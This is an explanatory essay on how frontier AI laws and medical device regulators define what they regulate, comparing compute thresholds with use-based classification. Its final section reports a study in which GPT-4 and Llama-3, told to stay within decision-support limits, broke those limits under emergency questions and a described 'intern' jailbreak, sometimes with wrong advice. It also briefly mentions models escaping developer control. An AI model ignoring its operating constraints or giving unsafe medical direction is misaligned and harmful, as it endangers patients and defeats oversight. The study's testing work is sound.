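# How to define the AI systems a law regulates when their capabilities keep changing

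## What a law must settle when it defines the AI it regulates

Laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, require the companies that build such models to test them, disclose information and report incidents. Each law must define which models or companies it covers, and the current definitions differ. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and so carries systemic risk. The company must therefore notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. In California, New York and Illinois, the same company has no duties for this model under the frontier AI laws, because their threshold is 10^26 operations.

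A law's regulated class is the set of systems or companies to which its duties apply. Ideally, this class would include exactly those that pose the risk the law addresses. California's SB 53, whose definitions are reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. No tool measures that risk directly, least of all in a model still in training, so the statute uses a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk.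 The proxy is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model.

A proxy can leave out systems that pose the risk (under-inclusion) or cover systems that don't (over-inclusion). SB 53 would miss a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations even if it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The statute would apply to a mediocre, harmless model if its developer had spent 2 × 10^26 operations on a poor training method.

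The harm from defining AI too broadly or too narrowly depends on the duties the law imposes. The state laws mostly require published documents and incident reports, so a definition that is too broad gives the developer of a harmless model some extra paperwork. The harm from a definition that is too narrow has no such limit. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' choice of duties on the ground that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Heavier duties, such as outside audits or approval before release, would place a greater burden on developers of harmless models and make a broad definition harder to defend.

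A definition must also settle whether it covers models, systems or companies. A model is the trained network itself. A system is a model with other parts added, including at least an interface through which people use it. The European Commission's published answers on the AI Act quote the Act's statement that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". One company trains a model, and other companies may build thousands of systems on it. The EU Act has separate rules for models and for systems. The American frontier laws put their duties on the company. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to, so a company can qualify before it has a finished model. The EU duties fall on the provider that places a model on the Union market, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends this to models that a company runs only internally, if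 they are essential to a service it sells or affect people's rights in the Union.

Giving a model a web browser and a command line changes the system and lets it do new things, but leaves the model and its training compute unchanged. The European Commission treats the typical AI agent (a model set up to act through such tools) as a system with a general-purpose model inside it. It adds that tool use and autonomy may count when it decides whether the model belongs in the top tier.

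### Three ways a definition goes out of date

A definition that fits when a legislature passes it can stop fitting because the field changes, the product changes, or people use the product differently. Each kind of change requires a different fix.

A fixed compute threshold can miss capable models once developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in two years, and a new model with that ability would no longer exceed the threshold in the state laws. It would still exceed the EU's lower threshold until the sixth year. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act's text as amended to July 2026, lists algorithmic improvements and better hardware as grounds for changing the threshold.

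The same progress also makes a fixed threshold cover too many models. As compute gets cheaper and budgets grow, models that are not among the most advanced pass a number that once marked the leaders. The EU definition is exposed to this problem because its top tier is meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, but its threshold is fixed at 10^25. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the number dated from 2023, that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. A fixed threshold can therefore miss models with dangerous abilities while covering ordinary ones.

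A model can change after release when its developer updates it. SB 53 adds the compute of later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training on a finished model) to the original total. A model that began at 8 × 10^25 operations and then received 3 × 10^25 more would total 1.1 × 10^26 and cross the law's threshold, perhaps under the same name. Smaller changes raise the harder question of whether an earlier assessment still describes the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text of SB 315, leaves much of that question to the companies. A large developer must explain in its own safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure.

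People can put an unchanged product to a new use. An employer might use a chatbot sold for drafting letters to rank job applicants. A compute threshold doesn't capture this change because it involves no new training. A law that lists risky uses can cover it if the list includes hiring, as the EU's does. Such a list needs updating, and the EU Act requires the Commission to review it every year.

### Kinds of threshold

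Most of the lines these laws draw are thresholds. The fullest account of how to choose one is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a working group that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice in September 2024. The report defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and gives heavier obligations to whoever exceeds it. US banking law, for example, sets a threshold at $250 billion in assets. The report points out that most risks vary continuously, whereas obligations change abruptly at a threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 brings its developer a full set of duties, while one trained with 0.99 × 10^26, only 2 percent less, does not. Thresholds also favor quantities that are easy to measure, even where the risk itself is not.

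Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible quantities into four types and find a precedent for each outside AI:

- Developer-level thresholds use a property of the company, such as its number of employees. US workplace safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer from keeping injury logs.
- Cost-level thresholds use what went into building the model, with training compute the leading example. The precedent is the Clean Air Act, which requires permits for plants that emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants a year.
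- Model-level thresholds use results on tests, for instance how well a model finds software vulnerabilities. Laboratories test children's products for lead in the same spirit, against a limit of 100 parts per million.
- Impact-level thresholds use the model's footprint in the world. The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its strictest rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

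The working group's default advice is to pick the quantity closest to the law's purpose. A law meant to spare startups should use company size, and a law against misuse of dangerous abilities should use tests of those abilities. But the closest quantity is not always practical. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists and measure its impact only after release, which is too late for any duty about how to handle the training data. Some quantities also lack an agreed method of measurement. Outsiders can check some quantities far more easily than others, and a company that alone decides whether a law covers it may decide that it does not. The working group cites earlier AI policy in New York as a case where this risk was evident.

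No type of metric is best in every respect. Test results measure the danger most directly, but they arrive late, and people still dispute which tests to trust. Training compute is known early but is a poor guide to how people will use the model. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, that it may work best as a first filter because it is easy to apply, and that ordinary measures of company size are generally a poor choice. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to change the metric as well as the number. Three months later, California enacted SB 53, which uses training compute alone for its basic tier and adds a revenue test for the heavier duties.

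Defining a product by its purpose is nearly absent from the typology. Purpose appears only under impact, in a remark that the type of use matters as well as the amount. The omission makes sense in a study of foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. But the EU Act identifies its high-risk systems by purpose, and product regulators relied on purpose long before anyone measured training compute in FLOP.

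### The definitions in December 2026

The table compares the current definitions. Its entries for the New York and Illinois laws are based on *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Its entry for the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a cosponsor of the bill.

| Law | Status | Trigger | Main duties |
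|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force. Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026; models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
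| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (amended March 2026) | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Much as in California, with penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
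| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Same as California | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill, introduced July 23, 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Transparency and incident reports; framework and yearly audit for large developers; continuing outside assessment for the very largest |

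Unlike the others in the table, the EU definition allows exceptions to its compute threshold. A provider above 10^25 FLOP may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as subject to those duties, so it can correct errors in both directions. The state definitions depend only on whether a model has used more than 10^26 operations. This gives companies certainty but leaves every misclassification in place until the law changes.

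In 2026 an amending regulation postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did not change the 10^25 presumption, so the Act's rules based on compute are enforceable sixteen months before the first of the postponed rules based on use. The Commission can now evaluate providers' models, restrict access to the market, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission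 was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat, was pressing for a committee vote the next month. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17. If passed, the act would bar states from imposing their own obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists all three state laws as targets. The gap with Europe would remain because the bill keeps the states' figure of 10^26, so the company with the 3 × 10^25 model would still have duties under EU law but none under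 the federal act.

Medical device regulators have the longest record of applying such definitions, because they have had to classify software, approve algorithms that keep changing and move products between risk classes. But a device's maker declares what it is for, whereas general-purpose AI models are sold for uses that nobody has listed.

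## Defining by use: how medical device regulators classify software

The duties that medical device law imposes depend on a product's intended use, meaning what the maker says the product is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device when it analyzes pictures of the retina to look for eye disease, but has no authority over software that analyzes the same kind of picture to decide who may enter a building. The building example comes from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's current guidance on programs that help clinicians make decisions.

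One argument for classifying software by use is that a wrong number on a screen injures nobody until someone acts on it. The harm then depends on the decision being made and on how much time there is to notice the mistake. The guidance illustrates this with pairs of examples. In one pair, the FDA chooses not to regulate a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does regulate a program that uses the same data to predict an event in the next 24 hours.

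Defining software by its purpose also helps regulators test it early. A company knows what its product is for before it has finished building it, so the law can require tests before the first sale. The purpose also stays the same when engineers find better methods. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, sells a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic built the first version with a form of logistic regression, an old statistical technique, and the second with gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible kind of machine learning. A definition based on purpose covers both versions, which would fall far below any compute threshold.

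### Classes and routes to market in the United States

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device mainly by its purpose. Roughly, a device is a product that its maker intends to be used to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The same definition applies to software and to physical instruments such as scalpels.

A device's class then determines its maker's duties. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, are subject only to general controls. The maker must register with the FDA, list its products, follow manufacturing rules and label the products truthfully. For class II, the FDA adds special controls, which it writes separately for each type of device. Class III is for devices such as pacemakers, for which neither set of controls gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. These devices need premarket approval,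 the most demanding route, in which the maker must prove with its own evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

Most class II devices take a shorter route, the 510(k), named after a section of the Act. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device legally on the market. Broadly, the two devices must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety. The predicate can be a device sold before May 28, 1976, when Congress enacted the modern device law, or one of a type that the FDA has since placed in class I or II.

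A device of a new type has no predicate, so it falls into class III by default, however harmless it is. Through the De Novo route, the company can ask the FDA to classify the type according to its risk. If the FDA agrees that class I or II is enough, later products can use the device as their predicate. Until 2012, a company had to submit a 510(k) and have it rejected before it could make this request.

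The FDA (2024) used this route for Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis. The software takes up to 22 items from a patient's record and assigns the patient to one of four levels of risk of having sepsis or developing it within 24 hours. Prenosis applied in May 2023, and on April 2, 2024 the FDA put this new type of device in class II. Under the special controls, a maker must test its software on representative patients whose data it did not use in training, and give a clinical justification for how it decided which of those patients had sepsis. It must also show that clinicians can interpret the results correctly, and keep checking the software's performance after sale.

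Two years later the FDA (2026) cleared software from another company, Bayesian Health, as substantially equivalent to ImmunoScore, although the two work quite differently. ImmunoScore makes a single prediction for a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Bayesian Health's software uses 115 items and updates its prediction within an hour of new data, for adults throughout the emergency department and the acute wards, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported that the other authorized sepsis tools all require a doctor to suspect sepsis first.

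One product helps a doctor assess an existing suspicion of sepsis, while the other raises that suspicion. Bayesian Health's application described both as helping clinicians assess the risk of sepsis, and in those general terms their intended use is the same. A narrower description would have made the uses different and might have required Bayesian Health to take a longer regulatory route. The special controls reduce the danger of such a broad comparison because they apply to every device of the type, so Bayesian Health had to supply its own clinical tests.

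### The 2014 risk grid

The American classes cover every kind of device. In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where national regulators coordinate their rules, proposed a scheme specifically for software. It assigns each product a category from I to IV, with IV for the greatest impact on patients, based on how much the product's output matters to the clinical decision and how serious the patient's condition is.

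| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software "treats or diagnoses" if someone will act on its output immediately, for example by giving therapy. It "drives" management if it aids a diagnosis, guides the choice of treatment or picks out early signs of disease. It "informs" management if it only supplies options or background. A situation is critical if a correct and timely decision is vital to avoid death or lasting disability.

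Sepsis ImmunoScore aids the assessment of a critical condition, which puts it in category III. The FDA's guidance describes a program for clinicians that identifies which class of over-the-counter drug is likely to help a patient's seasonal allergies and lists the medicines available. That program informs a decision about a non-serious condition, so it belongs in category I.

Software's place in the grid also depends on how its maker describes it. The same code would be in category IV if Prenosis had claimed that it diagnosed sepsis, and in category II if Prenosis had presented the score as background information.

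The grid has no legal force of its own, but the FDA refers software makers to it and summarizes it in *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*. The forum has since supplemented it with IMDRF (2025), which gives regulators more detail than the grid's nine cells by linking features of a program's design and use to the particular hazards they can create.

### Rule 11 in the European Union

The EU sorts medical devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. The step from I to IIa matters most to software companies. Makers generally assess class I software themselves, but from class IIa upward they need a notified body, an independent organization that checks devices before they go on sale.

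Under the EU's older device rules, most standalone software was in class I. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, changed this. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment now starts in class IIa. It moves to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's processes is also in IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

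The law firm Gleiss Lutz wrote in 2026 that Rule 11 leaves virtually no medical device software in the lowest class. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic Devices Regulations* (2025) says the rule affects even most apps that patients use to manage their own conditions. The allergy program, for example, is in the lowest category of the international grid, but it informs a decision about treatment. Rule 11 has no lower class for software that only informs such decisions, so the program's maker would need a notified body.

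The European Commission proposed a revision on December 16, 2025, and lawyers disagree about what it would do. A&O Shearman's *Medical Devices: EU Commission Proposes MDR and IVDR Revision* predicted that the new wording could put significantly more software in class I. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* called the changes modest and expected almost all device software to stay in class IIa or above. The current Rule 11 applies until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both adopt a revision, and they will probably alter the Commission's proposal. Covington's *European Commission Announces Long-Awaited Proposal to Simplify EU Medical Device Regulations* (2025) expected no change to take effect before the end of 2026.

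### The American exclusion for software that advises clinicians

The US Congress went in the opposite direction. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on December 13, 2016, removed some software from the definition of a device altogether. A software function is outside the definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
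2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The exclusion treats a clinician who can check the program's reasoning as a safeguard. It does not apply if a program gives the same advice directly to patients, as a chatbot that answers medical questions may do.

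Applying the criteria takes considerable judgment. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. In one of its examples, five consecutive measurements of the interval between heartbeats already count as a pattern, so software that analyzes them is a device.

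The third criterion caused the most trouble, because the statute does not define "recommendation". In September 2022 the FDA read the criterion narrowly. Software could meet it by giving the doctor a list of options to consider, but not by giving a single specific answer, a risk score for a particular disease, or any output meant for a time-critical decision. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argued that this went beyond the statute, which only requires software to support or provide recommendations and does not distinguish between one option and several. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) counted the current chairman of the Senate's health committee among the guidance's critics, who thought it was holding back useful products.

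The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, and reissued it on January 29 with a small correction. Under the new text, a specific output or directive still fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements, a policy it calls "enforcement discretion". This policy covers several kinds of risk score, including the estimate of future heart trouble.

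Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), two lawyers who specialize in FDA matters, observed in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that developers are in the same position as if their software were exempt, except that the FDA can change its mind. They also found it hard to locate the boundary between software that needs review and software that does not. A program that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours needs review, while one that estimates the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant does not, and the guidance sets no cutoff between a day and 90 days. Other examples separate chronic from acute conditions. A program may recommend a course of care for long-standing back pain without FDA review, but not for acute back pain after an injury.

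Whether software meets the fourth criterion can depend entirely on what its maker discloses. In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks cancer drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It identifies the full study reports and shows which studies best match the patient, so it is not a device. In another, software ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but does not provide those details, so it is a device. A company can therefore take a product out of the regulated class by explaining it better, which is a useful incentive. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the detail called for in the 2022 version was virtually impossible to provide, and the 2026 revision calls for less.

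Software that informs urgent decisions counts as a device no matter how well it explains its reasoning. A clinician in a hurry has no time to review that reasoning, and the FDA notes that people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. For this reason, the 2026 guidance still classifies software that raises an alarm about sepsis as a device.

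### Sepsis software before and after the FDA stepped in

Hospitals used software that warns of sepsis for years before the FDA authorized any. Epic released the first version of its sepsis predictor in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In April 2024, the FDA authorized sepsis software called ImmunoScore through the De Novo route. That route is open only to device types with no legally marketed predecessor, so the FDA had apparently cleared nothing comparable before then.

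For much of that period, the law was open to interpretation. The four criteria were in force, but the FDA had published its interpretation of them only in drafts, the last in September 2019, until it issued the final version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). A maker could argue that a risk score is information and leaves the decision to the clinician. Prenosis's chief executive, Bobby Reddy Jr., told MedTech Dive that the company had sought authorization before the FDA spelled out the requirement, and that some other companies were breaking the rules by marketing AI products without authorization.

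*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021, independently evaluated Epic's predictor. The study used the past records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The software had calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers compared these scores with whether the patient developed sepsis, which happened in 2,552 of the stays.

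The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic's predictor scored 0.63, well below what the company had reported. At the alert level the researchers examined, it missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67 percent) while raising alerts in 6,971 hospital stays. Only about one in eight of those alerts was for a patient who developed sepsis. The predictor also added little to what doctors already knew, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics.

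Part of the disagreement with Epic was over how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports a later study in which the predictor did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before a patient was tested or treated for sepsis. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent predictive ability came from treatment decisions doctors had already made.

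An FDA review might well have caught the first of these faults. The 2024 special controls require makers to justify clinically the definition of sepsis they test against, and Epic and the Michigan researchers differed on that definition. It is less clear that a review would have caught the second, because the FDA authorized ImmunoScore for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis.

The FDA's final guidance of September 2022 settled the argument over whether to regulate sepsis software as a medical device. *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a post that week on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, cited a headline from the health news site STAT that the FDA wanted AI tools that warn of sepsis regulated as devices. Older products stayed in use after the guidance. Epic released the second version of its sepsis software in 2022, and told Wong and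 colleagues that 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organizations still ran the original.

The second version performs better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At a setting that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that begins within the next 12 hours.

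These figures depend heavily on how predictions are counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. A regulator who defined the class by accuracy would have to choose between the two, whereas the FDA can decide that a sepsis alarm is a device without using either figure.

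The principle of defining by use did not fail here, since warning of a life-threatening disease is about as clear a medical purpose as software can have. But a maker initially decides for itself whether its product is a device, and for four years after Epic's release the FDA had no final guidance with which to challenge a maker that found it convenient to say no. The studies measured missed cases and false alarms, so they do not show how many patients, if any, this delay harmed.

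### How far the maker's word decides

In the United States, the FDA looks beyond a product's label to determine its intended use. Its regulations define intended use as the objective intent of the people responsible for the labeling, which the agency can infer from the product's advertising, its design and how the company sells it. A company whose salespeople promise a diagnosis therefore cannot rely on a disclaimer in small print. But the FDA does not treat a use as intended merely because the company knows that doctors have adopted it.

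Defining software by its use leaves room for dispute. WHOOP sold a fitness wristband that estimates blood pressure and presented the feature as a wellness aid. The FDA argued in a warning letter that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, so the product was a medical device whatever WHOOP called it. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the agency's argument was weak and that it had invented the concept of inherent association.

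In January 2026 the FDA reversed its position in new guidance on wellness products. A wearable that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can now stay outside device regulation if its maker intends the reading solely for wellness. The maker must not make claims about disease or prompt users to take specific medical action, and must validate any values that resemble clinical ones before showing them. The product may suggest that seeing a professional could help, but may not describe the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expected this rule to confuse people.

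The person wearing the band sees the same number under either policy, and someone worried about a high reading may well treat it as a diagnosis. The warning letter's approach would cover more of these cases, but companies could not easily tell in advance which measurements the FDA would consider inherently medical. The new approach is more predictable because it leaves most of the decision to the company.

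Even before the change, self-classification burdened some companies more than others. In Gonzalez and Newberger's experience, smaller and more cautious companies asked the FDA about features like those large technology companies were already selling, and the agency told them their products were devices. The two lawyers welcomed much of the deregulation, but warned that software giving clinicians risk scores or likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated it.

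A maker that disclaims a medical purpose can no longer advertise one, which hurts sales of some products more than others. A hospital has no reason to buy a sepsis alarm unless the maker says it detects sepsis. But a wristband that displays blood pressure or a chatbot that is good at medicine can sell without any mention of disease.

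## Defining by use: whether it works for general-purpose AI

A general-purpose model can draft a contract, screen job applicants or discuss a patient's symptoms, and its developer does not have to say which of these uses it intends. A law based on intended use therefore has to apply to something other than the model, usually the product another company builds on it or the decision it helps someone make.

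### The case for regulating use

The same output can be harmless or harmful depending on what someone does with it. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that safety is not a property of a model, and gave phishing as an example. A phishing email might be an ordinary note about an urgent deadline, with a link to click. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. An email service that scans links is better placed to stop the attack than the model's developer.

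Existing regulators also know their sectors. The FDA knows that a program that warns of sepsis needs different evidence from one that estimates the risk of future heart trouble, although both turn a patient's record into a score. A new AI agency would have to learn this for medicine and the equivalent for banking and hiring.

Regulation by use also spares developers the costs of regulating how other people use their models. If an employer uses a model to reject older applicants, a duty on the employer addresses the problem directly, while a duty on the developer raises costs for everyone who uses the model to write letters. Governor Newsom made a related argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on frontier AI. He objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. SB 53, which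 he signed a year later, does not make these distinctions either, but its duties are much lighter.

Several states already have use-based laws. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites Colorado's statute on automated decision-making, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act and California's rules on automated decisions. Whether these laws apply depends on "how people use a system, rather than how they build it". Maldonado sponsored a similar bill in Virginia, but the governor vetoed it in 2025.

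### The EU's high-risk list

The EU AI Act regulates use mainly through a list. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in an annex that covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control. (AI in regulated products such as medical devices can qualify separately.) The annex lists specific uses within these broad areas. For example, it includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness but not software that detects financial fraud.

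A company that sells a listed system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, ensure that it keeps logs and design it so that a person can oversee it. A system is exempt if it does not materially influence a decision, such as one that only sorts incoming documents into categories, but a system that profiles people is never exempt.

General-purpose products fit this scheme badly. Under Article 25, an employer who uses a letter-drafting chatbot to rank job applicants has given the system a listed purpose and legally becomes its provider, with the same duties as a company that sells hiring software. But the employer did not choose the training data and cannot inspect the model. The original provider must supply technical information and help unless it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider that includes this restriction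 in its terms of use can therefore leave the duties with the employer, who is less able to perform them.

The European Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. That omission became hard to defend after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while EU legislators were still working on the text. A year later, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models, arguing that the risk lay in applications and that codes of conduct would be enough for developers.

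The final Act instead regulates general-purpose models directly, for two main reasons. Companies that build on a model need information that only its developer has, so the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and share information with those companies. The legislators also concluded that some risks come from a model's abilities and can spread to every product built on it, so developers of the most capable models have extra duties regardless of how the models are used.

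### Dangers outside any declared use

A use-based law can't classify a model until someone states its purpose, and no one sells a model for making nerve agents. Criminal law already forbids that use, but prosecution comes after the attack and doesn't make the model harder to misuse.

Other dangers can arise before the model has any customers. Its developer might lose control of it during testing, or thieves might copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to report both kinds of incident, and larger ones to also report catastrophic risks from their internal use of a model, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

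Adding "internal research at an AI company" to a use-based law's list would bring these cases in, but it would also cover every other experiment at every such company. To pick out the dangerous ones, the law would need a second test, such as training compute or measured ability, and would no longer define the systems it regulates by use alone.

Use-based law is incomplete for these reasons, but legislators can still keep it alongside rules for models. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, which would override the state frontier laws, follows this approach by preserving "use- and deployment-based regulation of deployers and users". Maldonado favors the same division, confining frontier laws to exceptional risks and leaving discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to other laws. The EU Act puts both kinds of rule in one statute.

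The frontier laws and medical device law can both fail to cover a chatbot's advice about chest pain. Bad advice would injure one person, too few for the frontier laws to apply, and device law may not apply if the developer says the chatbot has no medical purpose.

### A test of general models as medical advisers

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) examined whether general models would stay outside the FDA's definition of a medical device if told to (*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, npj Digital Medicine). Their 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, gives the method and the rates of non-compliance.

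The researchers tested the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorized it, and that it had to obey two rules to keep its status. The model could only support a health care professional or offer recommendations, and could not replace or direct that person's judgment. They also said in the prompt that a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction would break the rules, especially in an emergency.

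The researchers then asked each model a question about preventive care, followed by one about an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid overdose. Finally, they sent a plea for help from someone claiming to be "just an intern", intended as a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get a model to break its instructions). They ran each of the five scenarios five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request. The table shows the share of final answers that gave device-like advice.

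| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from the "intern" | 80% | 36% |

The plain request in an emergency produced more violations than the jailbreak did, so users could get device-like advice without tricking the model. Llama-3 also began to give such advice in four of its answers about preventive care, then replaced the text with a refusal.

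The preprint describes all the advice as clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with its own table of selected recommendations. In that table, Llama-3 suggests aspirin for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, but aspirin treats neither. Some of the other advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for a trained clinician to carry out.

Weissman and colleagues concluded that a prompt is not enough to keep a model within a regulatory category. The FDA authorizes a device for a specific indication, but users can ask a language model about almost anything. The researchers suggested that developers could find better methods of confining a model to its approved use, or that the FDA could create a way to authorize "generalized" decision support that is not tied to one indication. They acknowledged that nobody yet knows how best to assess the safety of a product with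 such a broad use. They also found no category for software that advises bystanders, who may need to be told immediately to give naloxone for an overdose.

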